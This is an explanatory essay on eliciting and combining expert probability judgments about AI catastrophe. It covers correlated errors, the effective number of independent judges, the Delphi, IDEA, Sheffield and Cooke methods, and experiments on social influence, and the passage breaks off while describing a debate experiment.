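# Eliciting Independent Expert Judgments about AI Catastrophe

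## Why does it matter whether experts judge AI risk independently?

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining and combining experts' judgments, usually as probabilities. Nuclear regulators in Europe and the United States have used it to estimate how radioactive material would spread after an accident, and researchers now use it to estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. It is useful when people must make a decision before data are available. But it assumes that the experts have not all made the same mistake. If they have, consulting a hundred experts provides less information than a hundred independent opinions would.

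Published opinions on AI risk vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It also includes Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who offers no number but thinks the danger is much smaller than that of a nuclear holocaust. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports lower figures from a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

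Some of this spread comes from differences in the questions rather than in the experts' views. An AI catastrophe is a very large harm caused by AI, but each study sets its own threshold for "very large", such as a billion deaths, the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or a permanent loss of human control. AI extinction, meaning human extinction caused by AI, is a narrower outcome, so someone can consistently think a catastrophe is likely and extinction very unlikely. Readers can therefore learn very little from a probability without its threshold and date, and several of the numbers above lack one or the other.

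Nobody can check these forecasts against past outcomes either. A forecaster who often gives a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no past frequency to compare with a forecast, and if it ever does, nobody will be left to check. Harford points out that the standard method of forecasting research, which is to define a measurable outcome, set a deadline and wait, is not much use here. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the field has "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Hinton, whose own number appears in the Axios list, says that people who give such numbers are guessing wildly.

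Studies have mostly drawn on domain experts and superforecasters. Organisers recruit the domain experts for their knowledge of a subject such as AI or biosecurity. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. Neither group has a record on questions like the risk of AI catastrophe, and the two groups disagree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2022 tournament that brought them together, the domain experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

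The number of distinguished experts who are worried about AI catastrophe, or who are not, is weaker evidence if they didn't form their views independently. This matters because, with no outcome to check and no obvious authority, it is tempting to rely on that number. If forty out of fifty worried experts took their view from the same book, for example, all forty are relying on one argument. The argument may be excellent, but after the first reader, the other thirty-nine add much less support for it than thirty-nine independent judgments would.

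### Independence, disagreement and contact

Experts' judgments are independent to the degree that one expert's errors give no information about another's. The usual measure is the correlation between their errors, r. At r = 0, knowing that one expert guessed too high doesn't help predict whether another did, while at r = 1, one expert's error fully predicts the other's. Because the definition concerns errors, experts can give the same answer and still be independent, just as two accurate thermometers in one room show the same temperature.

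Disagreement among experts is weak evidence that they are thinking for themselves. A panel of a hundred could disagree sharply and still hold only two opinions, if it split into two camps of fifty and everyone in each camp repeated their leader's view.

Experts who judge separately can still make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges (five language models, each with two styles of prompt) choose the better of two responses on more than a thousand items for which the researchers already had trusted answers. Each judge voted separately, so none could influence another, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. Three leading models from three different companies were far more accurate, each right more than nine times in ten, but the correlation among their errors was 0.56, meaning they tended to be wrong on the same items.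 These figures shouldn't be applied to a panel of scientists, but the study does rule out discussion as the cause of the judges' shared errors.

### What correlation does to an average

The damage is easy to calculate. Suppose that n judges estimate the same quantity, that each judge's error has variance s², and that any two judges' errors have correlation r. The error of the panel's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Its variance is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², all divided by n²:

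variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The term (1 − r)/n comes from the errors particular to each judge, and it shrinks towards zero as the panel grows because averaging cancels those errors. The other term, r, does not change with the number of judges. If each judge's error is the sum of a private error and an error shared by the whole panel, r is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared error. At r = 0.2, a fifth of the variance in each judge's error is shared, and averaging cannot remove it.

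How many fully independent judges would do as well as this panel? The average of m independent judges has variance s²/m. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for m gives

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of independent experts is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between their judgments. With 100 experts and a fairly modest correlation of 0.2, this is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. Recruiting another 900 would raise it only to 4.98. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 5 here, but never exceeds it.

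| Correlation of errors (r) | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Study designers will usually gain more by reducing the correlation between judges' errors than by enlarging the panel. At a correlation of 0.2, going from a hundred judges to a thousand adds the equivalent of about a fifth of an independent judge, while lowering the correlation to 0.05 with the same hundred people adds the equivalent of twelve. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already worked out bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, with special attention to normally distributed errors, and remarked that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

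Nobody can say whether 0.2 is a realistic figure for human experts on AI catastrophe, because measuring the correlation between their errors requires the right answers. The best evidence comes from panels on other subjects, where experts also answered some questions whose true values the researchers could check. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined panels from a collection at Delft University of Technology. They marked each expert's middle estimate as too high or too low on every checkable item and then correlated the marks. In a panel of eight experts on the dispersion of radioactive material, the average correlation was about 0.55. By the formula, those eight are equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts, though this estimate is rough because the marks record only the direction of an error, not its size. Five investment managers forecasting office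 rents had an average correlation of 0.32, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent experts.

In the dispersion panel, all eight experts guessed too low on 8 of the 23 checkable items. Each expert tended to guess low, but that doesn't explain so many shared misses. Eight people with the same tendencies but independent errors would be expected to all guess too low on fewer than one of the 23 items.

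That panel was one of the worse cases. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels they tested, which they thought might be a weaker sign of dependence than many would have expected. But they also noticed that the rejections came mostly from panels with many checkable items, so the test may have been too weak to detect dependence in some of the others. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, later examined every study in the Delft database. Most methods of combining judgments assume that experts' errors are independent, but where the errors were correlated, methods that allowed for the correlation produced better forecasts than those that didn't.

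The effective number of judges accounts for scatter but not for a bias that every judge shares. If everyone on the panel leans too high by b, the average also leans too high by b, whatever the size of the panel. The expected squared error of the average is then b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n], and adding judges reduces only the s²(1 − r)/n term. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) treats bias and correlation separately in its model of group judgment. A judge's average answer may differ from the average truth, and the judges' answers may also correlate with one another.

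With many resolved questions, a researcher can distinguish a constant bias from errors that rise and fall together. AI extinction is a single question, so the researcher can't tell which of the two has shifted the whole panel to one side. The spread of the panel's answers doesn't reveal the shift either. If each judge's error has variance s² and any two judges' errors have correlation r, the expected variance of the answers around their own average is s²(1 − r). For a given s², the more error the judges share, the closer together their answers will be, so the shared error that makes the panel unreliable also makes it look more certain than it should.

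Majority votes need separate treatment from averages, because a hundred correlated voters can be more accurate than five independent ones. In a simple model from *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), everyone copies one common answer with probability r, and otherwise everyone answers independently. Suppose r is 0.2 and each person is right 70% of the time. The majority of a very large crowd is almost always right when its members answer independently and right 70% of the time when they copy, which comes to about 94% overall. A majority of five independent judges of the same quality would be right only 84% of the time. The ceiling of 1/r therefore does not carry over to majority votes, and Hossain and colleagues attach a similar caution to their own effective numbers.

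Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence when experts' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 will be wrong together about once in twenty million questions, so a unanimous verdict is almost certainly right. In a simulation where the variables behind their answers have a correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions. At a correlation of 0.5, it happens once in 66. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell these cases from the ones where all 14 are right.

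### Three routes by which experts lose independence

Experts' judgments most visibly lose independence when the experts influence each other during the study. For example, an expert who would have said 20% might see that the others said 5% and write down 10%. This may be learning if the others gave a reason the expert had not considered. Moving a stated estimate toward other people's only because they hold it, without new evidence or argument, is herding. Researchers can prevent herding in the first estimates by having every expert record one before seeing anyone else's, and can reduce it later by hiding who said what.

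Argument is harder to deal with, because a persuasive mistake spreads as easily as a persuasive truth. Discussion can make judges' errors both more correlated and smaller. For a large panel, the accuracy of the average depends mainly on rs², where r is the correlation between judges' errors and s² is the variance of each judge's error. If discussion doubles the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 but halves the variance, the average is almost exactly as accurate as before. A rise in correlation is therefore not enough reason to forbid discussion, but it is a reason to keep the estimates that people gave beforehand.

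Shared reading and a shared community shape experts' judgments before a study begins. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) treats the general problem, in which experts' opinions depend on one another because the experts hold some of the same information. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) gives a particular case. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician, had recently joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute when another mathematician, who had turned towards AI safety, gave him a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gowers found the book useful for organising his thoughts, but says it is hard to tell which of them came from reading and which from his own thinking, and that many other people have probably had even the ones he came up with himself. If he were asked in private for a probability, his answer would be sincere, but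 some of it would still come from the book.

No protocol can prevent this, because it happens before the invitations go out. Organisers can dilute it by recruiting people who have read different things and work among different colleagues, but variety does not fully make up for a less competent panel. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker AI judges to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 on one set of test items. On the same items, however, three of the leading models alone reached slightly more accurate majority verdicts than the mixed group (93.3% correct against 91.5%).

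Finally, organisers can push every answer the same way through their selection of participants and wording of the question, even if no participant has influenced another. For instance, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median near 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question had given 5%. In the terms used above, this effect is mostly b, and private answers and anonymity do not reduce it. Organisers control the wording, so they can test its effect by giving different versions of the question to randomly chosen parts of the panel and comparing the answers. The effect of recruitment is harder to address, because organisers can invite a broad range of people and report who declined, but they cannot randomly assign who cares enough about AI risk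 to take part.

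## How do structured methods keep judgments separate?

Organisers can't undo what experts read before a study, but they can control what the experts see of each other's answers during it. Several methods of expert elicitation do this, and all those described here begin with a private first estimate, which each participant records before seeing anyone else's answer. Participants in a Delphi study then see a statistical summary of the group's answers. Other methods add a conversation, and in Cooke's classical model the experts never see each other's answers.

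### The Delphi method

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US Air Force. In one of their first studies, completed in 1951, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. After several more questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

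The report stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer described the experiment publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), where they said the method was meant to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The experiment showed that the procedure could bring experts' answers together, but not whether those answers had moved towards the truth, because nobody has ever found out how many bombs it would take. Delphi studies on AI extinction have the same limitation.

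A typical study has four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary. The organisers choose a panel and send everyone the same questionnaire, and each expert answers without knowing who else has said what. The organisers then send back the median answer to each question and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and ask everyone to reconsider. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes the classic procedure, in which experts with unusual answers also have to justify them in writing, and the organisers circulate the justifications before the next round. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite anyone outside the interquartile range to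 defend their answer or reconsider it.

Organisers control the feedback to keep out "noise", which Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, used to mean talk that serves the interests of the group or its members and does nothing to solve the problem. The statistical summary is meant to remove the need for agreement. The final result is usually a median, so a minority can hold its position to the end and still have its answers counted.

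As Dalkey points out, the median is also guaranteed to be at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers are. If the truth is above the median, for example, everyone who answered below the median is further away. But this doesn't limit how far off the median can be.

A reader can't tell what the experts saw just from the name "Delphi" on a report. In *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) wrote that the method's design and use were "more of an art than a science", and their general description requires only "some degree of anonymity". They also describe a real-time version in which a computer compiles the answers as they arrive, so there is no wait between rounds. OBrien mentions a variant with no anonymity.

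### Methods that let the experts talk

Delphi participants can exchange written reasons, but they can't easily question each other. If one expert takes "AI catastrophe" to mean a billion deaths and another takes it to mean a permanent loss of human control, they might go through four rounds without noticing. The nominal group technique, the IDEA protocol and the Sheffield method all include a live discussion, and each keeps a different part of the process separate from that discussion.

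André Delbecq and his colleagues developed the nominal group technique for meetings. Participants sit together but begin by writing down their ideas in silence. Each person then reads out one idea at a time, in turn, while a facilitator lists the ideas without allowing debate. The group goes through the list to clarify it, then everyone ranks or rates the items in private and the facilitator adds up the results. The silence prevents the first speaker from setting the topic, and the private vote prevents people from seeing how their colleagues vote. However, everyone can see who proposed each idea. The technique is better suited to producing and ranking ideas than to estimating probabilities. O'Brien describes an experiment by Nutt in which groups of experts and groups of consumers used it to draw up health plans. A panel on AI could use it to list ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and then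 estimate their probabilities by another method.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") was designed to elicit numerical estimates. Each expert makes a private estimate before a discussion and another after it. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, trace it to the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. They recommend a panel of about 10 to 20 people, because studies have found only minor gains from having more than 6 to 12. That fits the arithmetic of correlated errors, since adding people whose errors are correlated to an already large panel barely improves the combined estimate.

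In the investigation stage, the organisers explain the questions at an opening meeting and the experts then work alone, usually for about two weeks. They must not discuss the study with other participants, though they can and should talk to anyone else. Two participants could therefore still consult the same colleague. Hemming and colleagues also advise organisers to hold back background data until the first round is over, because experts tend to anchor on it, staying too close to a figure they have seen even when it is irrelevant.

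To estimate the probability of an event, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and only then a best guess. The order encourages experts to think about extreme cases before they have a favourite number to defend. For a quantity, such as a number of deaths, the expert also says how likely the truth is to lie between the two bounds. Some people will give a range they are 60% sure of and others a range they are 90% sure of, so the organisers rescale all the ranges to a common level before showing them to the panel. If B is the best guess, L the lower bound, C the expert's stated confidence and S the common level, then

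new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

If an expert gives a best guess of 10, a lower bound of 4 and 60% confidence in the interval, the lower bound at the 80% level is 10 − 6 × 80/60, or 2. The upper bound scales in the same way.

The experts then receive a graph showing the group average and each person's estimate under a codename. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The aim is to share evidence and find out where people have understood the question differently. The experts don't need to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these, usually with equal weight.

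In one of Hemming and colleagues' examples, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The true figure was 0.14. In the first round, everyone put the density at 0.50 or lower except a participant codenamed LouLou, whose answer was so high that the group average was 10.16. After the discussion, LouLou and two others revised their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32. Nearly all of the improvement came from LouLou's correction, and the median of the first round must already have been 0.50 or lower.

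The codenames give experts less anonymity during the discussion, because someone who argues at length for a high estimate has more or less revealed which point on the graph is theirs. But the second estimate is still private, so experts can change their minds without announcing it.

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield method, which also begins with private judgments. Each expert writes down a plausible range for an uncertain quantity, then a median and quartiles. A facilitator turns each expert's numbers into a probability distribution, shows the distributions to the group and leads a discussion of why they differ. The experts must then agree on one distribution, rather than make a second private estimate. To make agreement possible, the facilitator asks them what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Experts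 can keep their own views, since someone who thinks the risk is high and someone who thinks it is low could both accept that such an observer would be very uncertain.

A decision-maker then gets a single answer that the experts have discussed. But because the experts work it out together, a senior or stubborn member can sway the whole group, and the agreed curve won't show who did. The facilitator has to prevent anyone from dominating in this way. The method also suits quantities better than single events. A panel could agree on a distribution for the number of people AI will kill by 2050, but for whether AI causes human extinction by 2050, it would have to settle on one probability.

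### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, took nearly the opposite approach. In Cooke's classical model, the experts answer separately, never see each other's answers and never revise their own. They also answer test questions from the same field, to which the organisers know the answers and the experts don't. The organisers then weight each expert's answers by how well that expert did on the test questions.

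Experts usually answer each question with three numbers: a low value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four bands, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would average 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bands. Suppose one expert's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1. Her calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, is about 0.83. Another expert, whose ranges were much too narrow, has counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 and a score of about 0.0000014.

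Calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, so the organisers multiply the calibration score by a second score that is higher when the ranges are narrow. The product is the expert's weight, and organisers usually set it to zero if the calibration score is below a threshold. The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The overconfident expert in the example would have almost no influence, however famous he was.

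The model rules out herding during the study, since the experts have no answer to herd towards, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The eight experts who shared so many errors about radioactive dispersion came from the Delft collection, which consists largely of studies that followed Cooke's method. The experts also can't learn from each other, so one who has misread a question or missed an important paper won't hear about it from the rest of the panel.

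This method is especially hard to apply to AI catastrophe, because organisers need test questions that are both checkable and similar to the real one. They can check a forecast of next year's spending on AI chips, but someone who forecasts that well may not be good at estimating the chance of human extinction. Hemming and colleagues still regard carefully designed test questions as the best way to assess experts when nobody can check the main answer.

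| Method | Private first estimate | Anonymity | Discussion | Revision | Method of combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Yes | Yes | In writing, through the organisers | Yes, over several rounds | Usually the median of the last round |
| Nominal group technique | Yes, as written ideas | Only in the final vote | Face to face | Through the final vote | Total of private ranks or ratings |
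| IDEA | Yes | Codenames on the estimates | Live or online, with a facilitator | Yes, once, in private | Average, usually with equal weights |
| Sheffield | Yes | No | Live, with a facilitator | Yes, as a group | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| Cooke's classical model | Yes, and it is final | Experts don't see each other's answers | None about the answers | None | Average weighted by performance on test questions |

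### What anonymity leaves in place

Anonymity removes some of the strongest pressures in a meeting. A junior researcher who thinks the risk is 20% doesn't have to openly contradict a famous professor who thinks it is 1%. The professor can later move to 5% without losing face. Talkative people also lose their advantage, which matters because, in Dalkey's words, there is "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge".

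But a Delphi participant can still see the median. An expert who said 30% and learns that the median is 1% knows she is far from the group, even if its members are anonymous. She might reasonably think the others know something she doesn't. How much she should defer to the median depends on how independently the others formed their views, which she can't tell from the median alone.

The rule about written justifications also pushes experts toward the middle. Experts already near the middle can leave their answers alone, but those outside the range have to defend theirs in writing each round. The easiest way to avoid that work is to move inside the range.

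Harold Sackman, who also worked at RAND, centred a long attack on the method on these problems. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) argued that only the first round of a Delphi study contains independent judgments, and that "independent judgment is destroyed once the participant knows how others have responded". Participants know that the final report will present the median as the panel's best estimate, so Sackman thought that showing them the median in effect gives them the correct answer. By the third or fourth round, even a determined dissenter may give in to spare everyone another questionnaire.

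Sackman compared this to an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. A fixed point of light in a completely dark room appears to drift, and Sherif asked people how far it had moved. Their answers varied widely when they were alone. When they answered in groups of two or three, they converged within a few sessions, although the light had never moved. Delphi panels also tend to converge within three or four rounds, and Sackman suspected the cause was the same.

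Another of his examples came from a 1938 study by Douglas McGregor, who asked 246 people to predict the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. The middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor then gave the same people membership figures for earlier years that were five times too high, and the middle half of their new answers ran from 160,000 to 180,000. The real membership was about 35,000, so the group had come to agree closely on an answer that was about five times too high.

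Neither experiment is quite a test of Delphi. McGregor's participants were following what looked like official statistics, which is sensible when you don't know the answer, rather than other people's opinions. Sherif's participants did respond to each other, but none of them had any knowledge to share because there was no movement to know about, whereas an expert panel may include someone who has noticed something important. Sackman took a more directly relevant result from Dalkey's own experiments, in which medians alone produced as much consensus as medians accompanied by participants' reasons. This makes it hard to argue that the reasons are the main cause of convergence.

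Sackman also doubted that the experts thought very hard about their answers. He took part in a Delphi study for Bell Canada. The organiser had told the panel that the 207 questions should take no more than an hour. Sackman finished in 65 minutes, an average of 19 seconds per question, and told the organiser that he had no confidence in his answers. He concluded that institutions should stop using conventional Delphi until somebody validated it.

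OBrien reports that the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an entire issue in 1975 to responses to Sackman's critique, and that Helmer, defending the method, called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception. Twiss objected that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support. Sackman had partly conceded this, saying he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable. Dalkey had also made clear that the method did not require unanimity, and that a significant spread of opinion might remain at the end.

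Dalkey's 1969 experiments offer better evidence for the defence. Dalkey asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, almanac-style factual questions and measured how far their answers moved between the first and second rounds. The size of the movement depended on how far a student's first answer was from the group median, as herding would predict, but also on how far it was from the truth, which the students had not seen. Conformity alone wouldn't produce the second effect, so the students must have drawn on some knowledge of their own when they revised. However, a student unsure of Peru's population has probably seen the figure before, while no expert has seen the true probability of extinction from AI. The median may therefore influence experts more on that question, because they have less knowledge to draw on.

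Helmer accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and that it needed more research. OBrien reviewed the evidence and judged that Delphi's validity had still not been established after 25 years. Researchers have since run many more tests of whether such methods improve accuracy. Sackman argued for abandoning Delphi more strongly than his evidence justified, but the answers in later rounds are still not independent, and Delphi's defenders could argue only that the revised answers might be better.

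### Five experts and a median

A small example shows how much an organiser can lose by keeping only the final round. Five experts privately estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, giving 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The organiser tells them the median is 1%, without any reasons or evidence. Each expert then moves halfway towards the median.

"Halfway" here means halfway on a logarithmic scale, where going from 0.1% to 1% is as large a step as going from 1% to 10%. This scale suits answers that differ by factors of ten or more. The new estimate is the square root of the product of the old estimate and the median. If the median is 1%, an estimate of 30% becomes about 5.5%.

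| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 0.32% |
| Expert B | 0.5% | 0.71% |
| Expert C | 1% | 1% |
| Expert D | 5% | 2.2% |
| Expert E | 30% | 5.5% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| Highest divided by lowest | 300 | about 17 |

The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest has fallen from 300:1 to about 17:1, so the panel looks much more certain than before, even though none of the experts has learned anything about AI. The median hasn't changed, so a report that gives only medians wouldn't show the narrower range.

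The mean has fallen by almost three quarters, from 7.3% to 1.9%. Most of the original mean came from Expert E, whose move from 30% to 5.5% lowers the total far more than the two lowest experts raise it by moving up. A second halfway step would bring the mean down to about 1.2%, and further steps would bring it closer to 1%. The mean would still drop to about 4.2% if the experts moved halfway in ordinary percentage points instead of on the logarithmic scale. This could matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected number of deaths is proportional to the probability it uses. Just because five people had seen a number, a government that used the mean would think the expected number of deaths had fallen to about a quarter of the earlier figure.

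Learning could produce the same table. Expert E might have discovered a mistake in her reasoning, and the two lowest experts might have heard of a danger they had overlooked. In the RAND bombing study, the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100:1 to about 2.2:1. If each expert had simply moved halfway towards the median three times, the ratio would have fallen from 100:1 to 1.8:1, so herding could account for all of the convergence. The seven experts could also have converged because they were teaching each other about bombs. The starting and finishing ranges aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

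For this reason, organisers should keep every first-round answer and publish it next to the same person's final answer, under a codename if necessary, with any reason the person gave for changing it. Readers could then see that Expert E started at 30%, and whether she moved because of an argument or only because of the median. Sackman complained that most Delphi researchers left out the spread of their first-round answers, and that graphs of the interquartile range hid half the panel. In the example, such a graph would run from 0.5% to 5% in the first round and from 0.71% to 2.2% in the second, leaving out Expert E both times. Hemming and colleagues' starfish graph is much better because it shows each expert's two estimates together, so readers can see that three people moved and that LouLou was one of them.

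## Do these methods improve accuracy where the answer can be checked?

Sackman and Delphi's defenders disagreed about whether people who see each other's answers become more accurate or only agree more. Nobody can settle this for the risk of human extinction, but it is easy to test with questions whose answers can be checked, such as the length of a border or whether a prime minister will resign by January. The tests support separating experts at the start of a study, but give little support to keeping them apart throughout.

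### What happens when people see each other's answers

The best-known evidence for isolation comes from *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). In the experiment, 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for answers within 40% of the truth. On two questions, the students learned nothing about the others' answers. On two more, they saw the group's average after each round, and on the last two they saw everyone's earlier answers.

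When the students could see other answers, their own converged, but the group's combined answer hardly improved. Lorenz and colleagues combined the answers with a geometric mean, which stops a few enormous guesses from dominating. On the murder question, where the correct answer was 198, the first answers had an ordinary average of 838 and a geometric mean of 174. The students also became more confident, and the correct answer ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so anyone relying on that range would have been more likely to miss it.

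"Undermine" is still a strong word for this, because the combined answer didn't get worse. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that shows what did change:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the answers from their own mean. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their mean is 110, which has a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors average 1,000, and the diversity is 900. If both people now move to 110, the average individual squared error falls from 1,000 to 100, but the mean is still 110. Something similar happened in Zurich, where the typical student became more accurate, but an organiser could have got the same benefit by averaging the first answers.

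Becker, Brackbill and Centola got a more favourable result in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They put online participants into networks of 40 people and asked them to estimate things like the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered alone, then revised their answer twice, each time after seeing the average answer of their neighbours in the network. In the decentralised networks, each person had four neighbours. In the centralised networks, one person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. There were 13 networks of each kind, plus eight control groups whose members revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

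| Measure, in standard deviations of the first answers | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised: error of the group's mean | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Decentralised: average individual error | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Decentralised: spread of the answers | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Control: error of the group's mean | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Centralised, central person on the true side of the mean: error of the mean | 0.56 | 0.32 |
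| Centralised, central person on the wrong side of the mean: error of the mean | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the decentralised networks, the error of the mean fell by about 11%, and it fell in 12 of the 13 networks. The gain is real but small, and a study the size of the Zurich one could easily have missed it. The spread of the answers fell by about 43%. The typical distance from the group's mean to the truth was about three quarters of the spread before participants saw any other answers, and slightly more than the spread afterwards. So influence made the groups more accurate but, as in Zurich, it also made them look more accurate than they were.

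The centralised networks did much better or much worse depending on the person at the centre. That person could help even when less accurate than the group. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 80, a central person who says 140 is further from the truth but still pulls the group in the right direction. An expert panel can unintentionally have the same structure if most of its members have read one famous researcher's estimate and few have seen each other's.

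### Why it matters who holds firm

The same procedure can help or harm because people don't all move by the same amount. Suppose everyone sees the group's mean, M, and person i, whose first answer was xᵢ, moves a fraction mᵢ of the way towards it. The new answer is xᵢ + mᵢ(M − xᵢ). The distances M − xᵢ add up to zero, so if everyone moves by the same fraction, the mean stays where it is. In general,

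new mean = M − Cov(m, x)

where Cov(m, x) is the covariance between the fractions people move and the answers they started with. If the mean is too high, it comes down when people with high answers move by larger fractions than people with low ones.

Suppose the truth is 100 and five people guess 90, 110, 130, 150 and 220, for a mean of 140. If everyone moves halfway to 140, the mean is still 140. If the two most accurate people (90 and 110) keep their guesses and the other three move halfway, the mean improves to 132. If the two most accurate people move halfway and the others keep their guesses, it worsens to 148. The range narrows in all three cases, so an organiser who didn't know the truth couldn't tell from the convergence whether the mean had improved.

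Becker and colleagues checked which of these cases their participants resembled. Among people whose first answers were equally far from their neighbours' average, those with larger errors tended to revise more, with a correlation of 0.25. Dalkey had noticed the same tendency in his students in 1969. It seems more likely that people had some sense of when they knew something about a particular question than that a few people were good at estimating everything, because accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on another (the average correlations were 0.04 and 0.03 for the two types of question). *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) proposes combining answers in a way that takes account of how strongly each person resists influence.

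The formula assumes that everyone sees the mean. If they see a different number, the group's mean can shift even when everyone moves towards that number by the same fraction. This is why the mean estimate of the five imaginary experts on AI catastrophe fell so far when they all moved halfway to the median. The Zurich experiment had a milder version of this problem. The students saw an ordinary average, which was usually too high, but the researchers scored them by a geometric mean, which was usually too low. Moving towards the feedback therefore happened to bring the geometric mean a little closer to the truth.

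Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 participants. They concluded that network structure alone can't predict whether social influence will improve accuracy, because the effect also depends on how the first answers are distributed. This is a problem for studies of AI risk, where the first answers can differ by factors of a hundred or more and a few high ones can account for most of the mean.

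### Small groups that argue separately

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people could talk to each other, whereas participants in the Zurich and network experiments saw numbers but couldn't ask about them. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people had 20 seconds to answer each of eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, each with a sixth person to record its decisions, and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again in private.

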